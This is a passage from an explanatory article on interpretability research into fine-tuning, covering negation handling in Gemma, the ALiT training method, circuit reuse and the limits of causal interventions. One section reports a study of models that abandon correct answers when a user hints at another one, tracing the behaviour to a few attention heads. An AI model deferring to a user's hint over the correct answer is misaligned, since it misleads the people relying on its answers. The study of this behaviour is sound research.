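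The neurons tended to promote the same few answers regardless of the original answer. Gemma therefore suppresses "Madrid" and promotes one of these answers, whether or not it is the one to be rejected. This process works across many questions, so it is more general than a link between "not" and one answer, but it is not a rule for excluding something. It fails when the suppression is too weak. In one head, the weight on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when Gemma succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

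Fine-tuning can hide this weakness. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma on questions from one dataset and tested it on new questions from that dataset and on five others. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). Diversity is one minus the share of the most common answer within a category, such as cities:

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | ALiT |
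|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, same dataset | 58.1% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Answer changed, other datasets | 46.9% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Diversity, same dataset | 90.9% | 8.0% | 86.5% |
| Diversity, other datasets | 80.1% | 39.1% | 76.3% |

A diversity of 8.0% means the most common answer made up about 92% of the answers in a category. Ordinary fine-tuning had mostly taught Gemma to give a stock answer, which is nearly always acceptable when a question excludes only one thing. When the question excluded the model's usual answer, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

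ALiT starts from the scores z that the untrained model gives to possible first words of the answer, and exaggerates the effect of negation on them:

target = z(original question) + β [ z(negated question) − z(original question) ]

ALiT uses the smallest β of at least 1 for which some other word beats the original answer by a required margin, which is larger when the model was more confident of the original answer. In the difficult cases, ALiT raised the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 40.2%. In the remaining cases it reached 67.1%, against 94.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both ALiT figures are lower than its overall scores in the table, so this comparison must select or weight the questions differently. ALiT avoids the stock answers, but because it amplifies the change that Gemma already makes, it may not give the model a way to check what it has to exclude.

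### New mechanisms or existing ones

Fine-tuning may build on existing mechanisms more often than it creates new ones. According to *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), earlier studies found that fine-tuning can strengthen an existing circuit (a set of components and connections that together perform a task), add a thin wrapper around abilities that stay in place, or bypass an ability without deleting it.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained a small Qwen model to answer from the text in its prompt when that text contradicts facts it had memorized. They identified the eight attention heads that mattered most by switching off one head at a time. Seven of the eight were the same before and after supervised fine-tuning, and also before and after DPO. None of them was among the top eight for recalling facts from memory.

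Before any training, Gupta and Gupta had also found a direction in the model's activations that separates following the text from following memory. Adding this direction to the starting model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. Subtracting it from the supervised model cut the rate of following the text to 27%, compared with 67% when they subtracted a random direction. The starting model scored 46% in a comparable control, so the subtraction removed more than the training had added, and its effect is less specific to the training than it looks.

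Mechanisms that exist before fine-tuning can also be shortcuts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user writes a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting eight attention heads undid 69 to 92% of these changes, while resetting random heads undid at most 8%. The eight heads were already present after pretraining, and most pretrained models followed such hints in plain text.

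Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B rarely answered correctly in a chat format, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. After fine-tuning on about 200 general examples without hints, it followed hints as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code had about the same effect. Fine-tuning can therefore activate a shortcut that is absent from the fine-tuning data.

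Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that many of the studies that found reuse used tasks the model could already do. They instead fine-tuned models on arithmetic the models were initially bad at. Most components stayed in the circuits, but the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Part of this difference may come from how changes are counted, because a component remains in a circuit as long as any of its connections does.

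LIT resembles the arithmetic experiments in one respect, since RoBERTa-large was initially bad at the "may" pairs. Fine-tuning could have connected the label "neutral" to an existing internal state that represents either the presence of "may" or the main claim being only a possibility. Both would be reuse, so finding reuse would not show whether RoBERTa learned a cue or a rule.

### Objections to interventions

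An intervention tests only the rule that a researcher proposes. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps. Researchers can also test rival rules on the same model. In the 2023 study of BERT, a rival rule whose only variable was the identity of the premise noun reached a match of 96%, close to the 100% for the favoured rule. The comparison was much clearer for the network that judged equality, where a similar rival stayed near 50%.

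A deeper problem is that, under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher who is free to transform the activations in any way can match any network to any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In one experiment, they got a 100% match on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

Restricting the transformation to a linear one, such as a rotation, avoids this result. Geiger and colleagues tried rotations on random networks in 2023. The match stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues reply that the restriction assumes networks encode features linearly, and there is evidence that some features are not. A high match is therefore only as convincing as this assumption. The 100% match for BERT was also measured on the swaps used to fit the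 rotation, so it may be somewhat too high.

Low and partial matches are hard to interpret too. The 2023 paper gives a small network for "p and q", with true as 1 and false as 0. Rounded, it computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is right for all four inputs. Suppose that p is false and q is true, so h₂ is 0.94, and a researcher copies in h₁ from a run where both are true, which is 0.60. If h₁ stood for p, the answer should become "true", but the sum is only 1.54. After a rotation by 20 degrees, the two numbers are simply p and q, and every swap matches. The first test failed because the researcher had looked at the wrong quantities.

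A partial match can also mean that the model treats different inputs differently. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to add three numbers. Early layers kept the numbers separate and the last layer held the total. For the layers in between, they tested rules for which two numbers the model had already added, but none matched fully. They therefore assigned different rules to different inputs and left some inputs unexplained. Covering more inputs lowered the match, so a researcher has to report both the match and the share of inputs covered. The groups of up to 98 MoNLI items are an early version of this approach, because they matched perfectly but covered only a small part of the data.

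A limited search found no interchange experiment on "may", but one could test whether RoBERTa uses the cue or the rule. The researcher would first look for an internal state that, when copied from "Bob may be cooking" into an ordinary entailment pair, changes the model's prediction to neutral, and then copy the same state from two other premises. If the state carries only the cue, copying it from "Bob, who may be ill, is cooking" should change the prediction to neutral, and copying it from "Perhaps Bob is cooking" should leave it as entailment. If the state carries the rule, the results should be reversed.
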